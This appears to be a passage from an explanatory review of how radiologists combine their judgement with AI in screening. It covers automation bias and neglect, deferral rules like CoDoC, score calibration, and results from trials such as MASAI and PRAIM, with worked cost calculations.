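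Across three experiments, 113 adults in Australia looked at squares of orange and blue dots, split about 52 to 48, and judged which colour was dominant. Each person made 100 judgements alone and 100 with an automatic aid. The instructions correctly gave the aid's accuracy as 93%. The aid named a colour in all three experiments, and in the first and third it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. In the third, participants also earned points for right answers.

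Participants got about 84% right alone and about 90% right with the aid. They would have got 93% by copying it every time.

The participants could also have done better than the aid. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, and it is 0 for someone who guesses. The participants' d′ was about 2 and the aid's was 3. If a participant and the aid made independent errors, and the evidence from each were weighted in proportion to its d′, their combined d′ would be √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, which corresponds to being right 96% of the time.

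Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how people might combine the opinions. A positive figure in the table means participants did worse than the model predicted.

| How a person might combine the opinions | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the evidence, giving the better judge more weight | +1.00 |
| Average the evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Shift one's own threshold by the best amount after seeing the aid's answer | +0.69 |
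| Flag if either flags | +0.46 |
| Let the better judge decide everything | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin in disagreements | −0.27 |

Participants did worse than they would have by simply letting the better judge decide every case. The rule that best predicted their overall accuracy was to follow the aid in 93% of disagreements, but they don't seem to have used it, because their answers leaned towards the aid's much less than it implies. Two explanations fitted equally well. Participants may have shifted their thresholds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, or each person may have followed the aid at a different rate, ranging from almost never to almost always. Bartlett and McCarley thought the first more plausible. The strength-of-evidence numbers made no detectable difference.

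Judging coloured dots for 45 minutes is very different from reading mammograms. Still, the conditions favoured the participants, because the aid's errors were random, and so unrelated to their own, and they saw on the screen after every judgement whether they were right.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Professional readers had similar trouble. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The main analysis covers two broad kinds of abnormality. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probability for each abnormality and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. One group read different cases under each of the four conditions. A second read the same cases under all four, at least two weeks apart, and a third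 read each case first without the AI and then with it. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% of the way towards the AI's, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The study calculated that an ideal combination of the radiologists and the AI would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

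The average effect combined gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI helped radiologists when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and made them perform worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

To explain this pattern, the researchers fitted a model in which a radiologist's final estimate is a weighted sum:

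final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

The model weighs the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own reading in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the abnormality is present. An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1 and count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting model, the weight was 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. Radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence far too little weight, an error called automation neglect.

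Moving too little in the right direction would do no harm by itself, since it is still an improvement. The more damaging error was that radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow raised both a radiologist's suspicion and the AI's score, the radiologist would count the shadow twice.

Double counting can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose an abnormality is present in 15% of patients and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. That is higher than the base rate, but it should lower the radiologist's suspicion if they have already seen a shadow that would normally lead the AI to give 50%. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas ideal reasoners would have lowered them. According to the model, the radiologists adjusted in the wrong direction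 in 22.5% of readings.

The study has limits as evidence about screening. Its participants read cases from hospital patients with possible chest disease, and their accuracy was measured against the judgment of five specialists, who could be wrong. The AI was an academic program from 2019, and a better one would make fewer of the intermediate predictions that made radiologists less accurate. Even with this program, 48% of the radiologists improved. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, which requires a way to decide which cases go to which.

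*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when double counting should matter. In the model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly. If the AI mostly has information that the person lacks, even people who double-count benefit from it. If their information overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes these people worse and only a strong one helps. If the overlap is high, assistance is never the best option, and the best option shifts from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

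A radiologist and an AI reading the same mammogram presumably use much of the same information, so AI marks and scores may add little. The overlap could be smaller if the radiologist also saw earlier mammograms and clinical history that the AI did not. In the model, automation eventually outperforms collaboration at every level of overlap, but only because the model assumes that the AI keeps improving while people never get better at using it.

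### Automation bias

Radiologists who give software too little weight on average can still make particular mistakes by following it. The best-known demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

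| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The sizes of these drops can't be assumed to hold in a clinic, because the experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, which combines the help from one with the harm from the other. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in actual use.

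In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with marks from commercial software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Readers who would have found a cancer on their own apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance, and eye-tracking showed that they fixated slightly less often on these cases.

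Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the software on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, whereas automation bias would suggest a fall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full study, describes one such case. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it unaided, but only two did so with the software. The software's three marks had suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and a low score may have reassured readers about a region that had worried them.

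The drop of 32 percentage points in readers' sensitivity applies only to cancers that the software misses. If the software missed 20% of cancers and the same drop held, overall sensitivity would fall by 6.4 points. Readers would have to gain 8 points on the other 80% to offset this. A programme needs to know both the loss and the gain to tell whether the marks do more good than harm.

Several findings favour AI support more. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) concludes that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time viewing suspicious areas. According to Technology Networks, 12 radiologists took part and half of the 150 cases included cancer. This is compatible with Taib and colleagues' result, because software that is usually right can help on average and still do harm when it is wrong.

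Experience may also protect against false marks more than Dratsch and colleagues' figures suggest. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked a false aneurysm, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. However, each experience level had only three readers.

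People may even be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a mistaken first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI's threshold produced too many false alarms.

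### Can the design of the system reduce the bias?

An obvious remedy is to hide the AI result until the reader has made a decision, so that a missing mark cannot lead the reader to cut the first search short. The German system that Eisemann and colleagues studied holds back its alerts until then but not its "normal" tags, which could still lead readers to rush a case that the software has wrongly tagged.

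Readers who decide before seeing the AI's opinion may still give it the wrong weight. The third group in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment read every patient without the AI before reading with it. The estimates of automation neglect and double counting include this group but pool it with the radiologists who read the same patients at intervals, so they cannot show how much deciding first helped.

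*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, and others trusted the AI more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A programme that records decisions both before and after the reader sees the AI output can at least identify which ones changed and check whether they improved.

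Dratsch suggested other measures to the Radiological Society of North America, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiments give limited support for showing probabilities or increasing accountability. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when shown numbers for the strength of the evidence, and Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw probabilities throughout. Points in one experiment and cash bonuses for accuracy in the other made no clear difference, though a bonus is a weak substitute for responsibility for a patient.

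Taib and colleagues recommended changing the threshold. If readers can dismiss false marks but lose sensitivity when a mark is missing, the software should err towards marking too much. More marks would slow reading, however. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 with four or more. Readers might also dismiss false marks less successfully if there were many more of them.

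### Would readers in a real programme behave differently?

A person working with a machine may well detect more than either alone. In Taib and colleagues' test, two thirds of the cases had cancer, the software had missed more than a third of those cancers, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Readers in a screening programme, by contrast, work with the same software for months or years, and could learn which of its marks to ignore and where it tends to miss cancers. They also have colleagues who may catch their mistakes.

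Some of these differences could make matters worse. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, puts the prevalence of disease in North American screening at about 0.4% and warns that misses become more common as prevalence falls. Readers may also relax if they know that another check will follow. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that investigators studying a workflow with an additional "Safeguard Review" acknowledged that knowing about the review may have influenced radiologists' recall rates.

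Learning from experience also requires feedback. Bartlett and McCarley's participants got it within seconds and still used the aid poorly. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the aid did not mark may not find out for a year or more, after reading thousands of other mammograms.

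## Which images should be sent to a person?

A screening programme can have software score each image first, then use the score to decide which images need a person. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI advice gained nothing from it on average, which is a reason to consider giving each image to either the software or a person, rather than both.

### The clearing cut-off

Suppose the software gives a woman a probability s of having cancer. If it clears her image and no person reads it, the only possible error is a miss, so the expected cost is

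s × M

where M is the cost of a miss and F, as before, the cost of a false alarm. If a person reads the image, the programme pays the reading cost c, and the person may make either kind of error:

c + s × (1 − Se) × M + (1 − s) × (1 − Sp) × F

Se and Sp are the person's sensitivity and specificity on images with that score. Clearing the image without a person is cheaper when

s < [c + (1 − Sp) × F] / [Se × M + (1 − Sp) × F]

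Suppose we give a false alarm a weight of 1, a miss 60 and a reading 0.01, and the person has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98.5%. The cut-off is then 0.025/45.015, or about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 images, roughly a fourteenth of the average risk in the earlier example. At this risk, 10,000 images would contain 5.6 cancers on average, and the reader would find 4.2 of them. Finding those cancers would offset about 250 false alarms. This equals the burden of using the reader, because the readings count as much as 100 false alarms and the reader would raise another 150.

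| Inputs | Clear below (cancers per 1,000) |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.56 |
| Reading costs nothing | 0.33 |
| Reading costs 0.1 | 2.6 |
| A miss costs 20 false alarms | 1.7 |
| A miss costs 1,250 false alarms | 0.03 |

Below 0.33 cancers per 1,000 images, even free readings do more harm than good, because the reader's false alarms outweigh the few cancers found. The sensitivity and specificity used here are those of the pair of radiologists in the earlier example, so a programme that double reads should count two readings per image. This raises the cut-off that includes the cost of reading to about 0.8 per 1,000.

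The cut-off applies to each image, so a low average risk among the cleared images is not enough. If software cleared images with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1 per 1,000, the average would be 0.5 per 1,000, but 44% of the images would be above the cut-off of 0.56.

With the same inputs, recalling a woman without asking a reader first is cheaper when her probability of cancer is above about 6%, because a reader who misses a quarter of cancers would wrongly clear too many women. But readers probably miss far fewer of the cancers that score this high. If they found 95% of them, this upper cut-off would rise to about 24%.

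### Calibration

The formula works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often disease occurs. For example, of the women whose images score 1 per 1,000, one in 1,000 should have cancer. Transpara's scale from 1 to 10 isn't a probability, so a programme would first have to measure the cancer rate at each score.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) calibrated the scores of an AI system that judged whether statements were true. They sorted the raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. Their 41,969 statements gave them about 210 per bin, which was plenty because about two thirds of the statements were true. In screening, 210 images at the cut-off would contain about 0.1 cancers on average. To show with 95% confidence that the cancer rate in a bin is below 0.56 per 1,000, a programme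 would need about 5,400 images with no cancers, and would have to follow those women long enough for interval cancers to appear.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a programme moves its software to a population with twice as much cancer, and the images otherwise look the same, a score of 0.5 per 1,000 will correspond to a true risk of about 1 per 1,000. The software would then clear some women whose images should have been sent to a reader.

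A calibrated score can still be useless. Software that gave every woman a risk of 8 per 1,000 would be perfectly calibrated in the example population, but it wouldn't show which women are at higher risk. Software that ranks women well but reports twice their true risk is much better, because the programme can halve the scores.

### Why a reader's average accuracy is the wrong input

Whether to send an image to a radiologist depends on how well radiologists read images with that score, so the overall sensitivity that programmes publish is the wrong figure to use in the formula. Cancers with low software scores are probably fainter than average. If a radiologist who finds 75% of all cancers finds only 30% of these, the cut-off rises from 0.56 to 1.4 per 1,000. Healthy images with low scores are probably easier to read, and if specificity on them is 99.5%, the cut-off falls to 0.8 per 1,000.

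Some evidence suggests that the same cases are easy for people and software. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's participants judged statements without seeing the AI's assessment, they tended to be slightly more accurate on those where the AI was confident.

Readers' accuracy may also change when software chooses their images. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images, which an algorithm had selected to leave to people, into smooth and non-smooth. Some participants saw a balanced mix, while others saw mostly one type and were less accurate on that type. The researchers suspect that these participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their own judgment, but that explanation comes from an exploratory analysis.

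The same researchers tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, in which about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed about 10% of images to a person, those included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. This is desirable in screening, because diseased images most need a reader, but it also makes disease more common among the images readers see. If software cleared 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms and missed three of the 80 cancers, prevalence among the rest would rise from 0.8% to 1.9%. Readers might then miss a smaller share of cancers, since people searching for disease miss more of it when it is rarer. A programme therefore can't assume that readers will be as accurate as before.

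### Learning the rule from past cases

A programme can estimate the whole rule from past cases instead of working out Se and Sp separately for each score. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. For each past case, the algorithm needs the AI's output, the person's opinion and the true diagnosis. It then searches for the routing rule with the lowest total loss, counting both wrong decisions and people's time.

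The simplest method sends an image to a person when the AI's confidence is below a threshold. This ignores whether the person would do better. Other methods train a second model to predict human errors and compare its output with the AI's confidence. Some train the AI and the routing rule together. Two-stage methods train only the routing rule and leave the AI unchanged, which suits hospitals because they usually can't modify commercial software.

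*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, an early medical example of the two-stage approach. CoDoC uses the AI's scores but never the images. From past cases, it estimates how those scores are distributed in four groups, defined by whether disease was present and whether the clinician thought so. It uses these distributions to calculate whether the clinician or the AI would give the better balance of sensitivity and specificity at each score. The screening programme chooses how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity. CoDoC defers to a clinician wherever the clinician has the advantage, typically at middle scores, and leaves very low and very high scores to the AI.

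The estimates need smoothing because cancers are scarce. With few cases, many pairs of thresholds fit the past data equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets but helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers available for setting the rule.

Their main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred to the ordinary double reading, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for double reading of everyone, and specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1%. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the preprint's specificities imply only about a fifth.

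The preprint also claims, with weaker support, that CoDoC was more accurate than double reading when it deferred to just one reader, who read only 15% of the images. Specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher than with double reading, but sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, within the study's generous non-inferiority margin of five points. In 10,000 women with 80 cancers, this arrangement would avoid about 40 false alarms and miss between two and three more cancers, or about 15 fewer false alarms per additional miss. If a miss is as bad as 60 false alarms, the arrangement is worthwhile only because it saves readings. If each reading saved is worth 0.01 of a false alarm, the total benefit rises to the equivalent of about 92 false alarms per additional miss.

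All of this work used old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research purely theoretical. No radiologist knew that a machine had chosen the cases, so the test couldn't measure whether that knowledge would change their behaviour.

CoDoC also shows when deferral doesn't help. The researchers applied it to chest X-rays from 23,954 people tested for tuberculosis in Dhaka, using five commercial AI systems. With three of them, deferring some cases to a radiologist reduced false alarms without an appreciable loss of sensitivity. With the two best systems, deferral didn't help. To find out whether a better rule might have worked, the researchers gave the algorithm an unfair advantage by letting it use up to ten separate score ranges and train on the test cases. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. The radiologists presumably still got some cases right that the software got wrong,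 but the score couldn't be used to identify them.

### Does an option to read with AI help?

A router could have a third option, sending the image to a person together with the AI's opinion. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this for 14 pathologies (types of abnormality) on Collab-CXR, the public dataset of 324 images from the chest X-ray experiment. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the opinions on each image into a single "reader".

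| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
| Router choosing between AI and unaided radiologists | 92.0% |
| Router that can also choose radiologists with AI | 97.5% |

The last router sent 38.2% of cases to people. Taken at face value, the results show that it removed about two thirds of the errors that the best single method made.

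It is hard to accept because the router also reached 97.5% when it was given only the name of the pathology, with no information about the image or the AI's output. Such a router has to treat all images alike for any given pathology. For example, it might send every question about fractures to the AI and every question about an enlarged heart to a radiologist. Apart from chance variation, its accuracy therefore can't exceed the average accuracy of the best option for each pathology.

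Sun and colleagues show the accuracies for each pathology only as bars in a chart, without figures, so readers can't check the average directly. It is still possible to work out what 97.5% would require. Suppose first that radiologists with AI always fall somewhere between the AI and unaided radiologists. The best option is then always one of those two, and

average accuracy of the better one = midpoint of their averages + half the average gap between them

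The midpoint is 91.95%, so reaching 97.5% requires an average gap of about 11 percentage points per pathology. With that gap, a router without the third option should also have reached 97.5% by choosing the better of the two for each pathology, but it reached 92.0%.

Radiologists with AI could do better than both the AI alone and unaided radiologists on some pathologies. Even if they do, and never do worse than both, their overall average is only 92.3%, so the gap between the AI and unaided radiologists must still average at least 5.2 points. The ordinary router should then have reached about 94.5%. The conflict would disappear only if AI advice made radiologists much better than both on some pathologies and much worse than both on others. In the researchers' own simulations, built to resemble Collab-CXR, radiologists with AI fell outside the range between the AI and unaided radiologists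 on only about one or two pathologies in 14.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the ordinary router failed because it overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. That explanation is not very convincing when the router had to choose between two readers for each of 14 pathologies, particularly if the gaps were as large as 11 points. The result is possible, but a programme should see the accuracies for each pathology, and preferably an independent replication, before relying on it. The researchers also report gains on two larger datasets, but they simulated the radiologists' responses to AI advice there, so those results can't establish how real radiologists respond.

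### Automate or assist?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky have a more economical way to compare automation with assistance. They measure one function, V(x), which is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The programme should automate wherever

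V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and give the remaining cases to people.

Measuring V(x) captures the effects of people's knowledge, biases and effort without having to explain them. It also lets a designer predict how untested arrangements would perform, provided that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, they must do equally well with a report of "50%" whether the AI is unsure about every such case or the report combines cases it is almost sure are positive with cases it is almost sure are negative.

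In a test of the method, 1,501 paid American participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true after seeing a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could look things up. When the AI's probability was 50%, participants were right about 62% of the time, so they added useful information. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying its answer. A second experiment, with about 2,000 people, compared several arrangements.

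| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, unaided people decide the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people who see its probability decide the rest | 74.9% |

Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gain was small because the AI's predictions on these cases carried little information, and V(x) hardly changed over that range.

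In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the results of using a much stronger system, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best division of work would still give people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to about 86.7%.

The method carries over to medical images, but it must minimise expected loss rather than maximise accuracy, because screening software could be almost perfectly accurate by clearing everyone. For each score, a programme should measure the expected loss from a person's decisions, add the cost of reading, and compare the total with the expected loss from clearing or recalling the woman automatically. It could estimate the loss from a person's decisions using readings in which radiologists saw a calibrated score, as long as it knew which women turned out to have cancer.

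The numbers from the fact-checking study don't apply to mammograms. About 65% of the statements were true, whereas fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a cut-off of 33% is meaningless for mammograms. The fact-checkers also mainly overrated their own judgment, whereas the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment mainly underrated the AI. The fact-checkers gave their own judgment a weight of 1.6 and the AI's evidence 0.8, where 1 would be ideal for each.

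The condition that accuracy depends only on the stated probability is also less likely to hold for images. A radiologist and an AI system look at the same picture, whereas a fact-checker can search the web for evidence the AI doesn't have. The radiologist's and the AI's errors are therefore probably more closely related than in the fact-checking experiment, where the correlation between people's and the AI's assessments was between 0.13 and 0.20. Screening software can also mark a suspicious spot, which gives the radiologist more information than a probability does. Marks might therefore help on uncertain images, even though probabilities added almost nothing for uncertain statements, but finding out would require an experiment with images.

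### How deferral fails

Some software's stated confidence has little to do with whether it is right. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, general systems that answer questions about pictures, on 3,888 slices from brain scans. Each model said whether a slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality and stated its confidence. For patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, the researchers tried every possible confidence threshold after seeing the results. No threshold kept any model's error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less. At a 10% limit, the best model could handle 24.4% of the slices, and none of the others could handle more than 2.5%.

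The models' confidence mostly reflected which answer they gave. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it wrongly reported one. A test on healthy volunteers would have been badly misleading, because the models that looked safest there were among those that missed the most tumours. Rescaling the confidence can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the cases. These were openly available models without special training for screening, so the result is weak evidence about dedicated mammography software, but it is a good reason to test any confidence score on the population that will depend on it.

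Software can also give a confidently low score to images unlike anything in its training data, such as those a new scanner or an unusual implant may produce, and a rule based on the score would then clear them. Some deferral methods check separately for novelty and send unusual images to a person whatever their score. Retraining the rule on local cases can also help. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied their mammography AI to a new American population, it became less accurate than the radiologists there. After they refitted their deferral rule, CoDoC, on 8,783 local examinations, the combination of AI and radiologists had a sensitivity of 56.9%, compared with 50.0% for radiologists alone, at similar specificity.

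The rule's quality also depends on the diagnoses used to train it. In another American dataset, the researchers counted a cancer only if a biopsy found it within 120 days. Radiologists' measured sensitivity was 96.7%, compared with 62.7% for first readers in England, where follow-up lasted 39 months. Part of that gap comes from cancers that grew after the English screen. But doctors mostly biopsy women whom a radiologist has flagged, so data with a short follow-up leaves out cancers that radiologists missed. An algorithm trained on such data will overestimate radiologists' accuracy and send them too many images.

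Errors that affect some groups more than others are harder to notice. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) point out in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* that an AI system with good average accuracy may do worse for some groups of patients, which changes who should get a human reader. Their system trains separate models for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex or race, then learns to divide cases among the models and clinicians without being told a new patient's group. CoDoC also had no information about age, but it happened to defer more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised too many false alarms. It still did no better than the radiologist for those women.

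Deferral also limits the training data a programme can collect, because images that software clears on its own never get a reader's judgement. A programme that wants to update the rule has to keep sending readers a random sample of the images the software would otherwise clear.

Finally, if there are too few readers for the images the rule sends them, the programme has to raise the cut-off until they can keep up. In the earlier example, clearing every image below 2.6 per 1,000 amounts to treating one reading as being as bad as 0.1 of a false alarm, ten times the original figure. Counting images may also understate the remaining work, because the images left for people tend to be the difficult ones. If each remaining reading took 50% longer, CoDoC's 66% reduction in readings would save only about 49% of reading time.

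A fixed cut-off also makes the workload uneven, because the number of high-scoring images varies from day to day. A programme could instead send its readers the same number of images every day, starting with the highest scores. But then whether a radiologist sees a woman's mammogram would depend partly on who else was screened that day.

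## What happened when AI took over part of the reading but a person still saw every mammogram?

Researchers tested CoDoC and the other deferral rules on old records or in experiments. They have also used AI in working screening clinics, where at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The four main prospective studies are MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD in Sweden, PRAIM in Germany and GEMINI in Scotland. All four found more cancer with AI, but each used it differently.

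| Study | Women | What the AI did | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 105,934 | Decided whether one or two radiologists read, and marked suspicious spots | Random assignment |
| PRAIM | 461,818 | Tagged images as normal and alerted radiologists to possible misses | Radiologists chose whether to use it |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 55,581 | Read every image separately, alongside two radiologists | All readers read the same images |
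| GEMINI | 10,889 | Checked images that two people had already read | Same women, before and after the AI check |

### MASAI: one radiologist for most women

In MASAI, two radiologists read each examination with a Transpara score of 10, and one read each of the rest. According to Sossavi and colleagues' review, the software showed radiologists its marks only for scores of 8 and above. Women in the comparison group had ordinary double reading without AI.

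*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that this arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44.3% in an interim analysis of about 80,000 women. Reading time probably fell by less, because the most suspicious images still had two readers and usually take longer to read. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. The AI group had 44 more recalls, according to the counts in Sossavi and colleagues, and 41 more cancers detected, so it had only three more false alarms. Chance could have shifted the difference in false alarms by several dozen either way, but the trade-off is still far better than any in the worked examples.

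Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results, after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and similar across age groups and levels of breast density. Diagnostic Imaging reports sensitivities of 71.1% and 60% for women with extremely dense breasts, in whom tumours are hardest to see.

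MASAI changed the number of readers, added marks and made recall the default for the highest-risk 1% of women all at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. A programme that dropped the second reader but left out the marks or the default recall might not get the same results.

### Did AI reduce interval cancers by 12%?

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which AI was widely reported to have reduced by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts behind this figure, 82 with AI and 93 without. The women screened with AI did have 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial did not establish that AI caused the reduction, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* claims.

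The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, including no change. If AI had no effect, the 175 interval cancers would tend to split about evenly between the groups, but a gap of 11 or more would still appear by chance in about two out of five trials.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether AI-supported reading increased interval cancers by more than 20% compared with the old method. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading narrowly met this standard. A large increase is therefore unlikely. To show a reduction, the whole confidence interval for the ratio would have to lie below 1. With a ratio of 0.88, that would take a trial more than five times as large.

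Press reports also emphasized the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 compared with 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Even the largest gap, in the aggressive subtypes, would arise by chance about one time in nine.

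The non-inferiority result is valuable even without the 12% reduction in interval cancers. For every 10,000 women screened, an 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers, while the arrangement saves almost 9,000 readings. A programme short of radiologists might accept even this worst case, which is not the most likely outcome.

### PRAIM: when radiologists choose whether to use AI

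PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it did not assign women to groups. Instead, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites chose for each examination whether to use their ordinary software or the company Vara's viewer, with its "normal" tags and delayed alerts. The AI did not replace either of the two radiologists who read each examination. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of the two used the viewer, and in 59% of these examinations only one did.

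Letting radiologists choose which software to use distorted the comparison, because they could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before deciding. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest because it could enlarge all four views at once and made it easier to share annotations at consensus meetings. The switching left the comparison group with more suspicious examinations, and so with more cancer to find.

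| | AI-supported | Ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations tagged normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 others | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 overall, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 overall, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

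A simple correction is to give both groups the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations. This raises the detection rate with AI to about 6.9 per 1,000 and lowers the rate without AI to about 5.6. Eisemann and colleagues also had to allow for differences between radiologists, because some pairs used the viewer much more than others and pairs differ in how much cancer they find.

They did this by calculating each examination's propensity score, which is the probability that it would be AI-supported, given its tag and the pair of radiologists who read it. Overlap weighting then weights each examination by its probability of having been in the other group. An AI-supported examination from a pair who almost always used the viewer counts for little, because there are few similar examinations without AI support to compare it with. Overall, the kinds of examinations that were about equally likely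 to be in either group count most.

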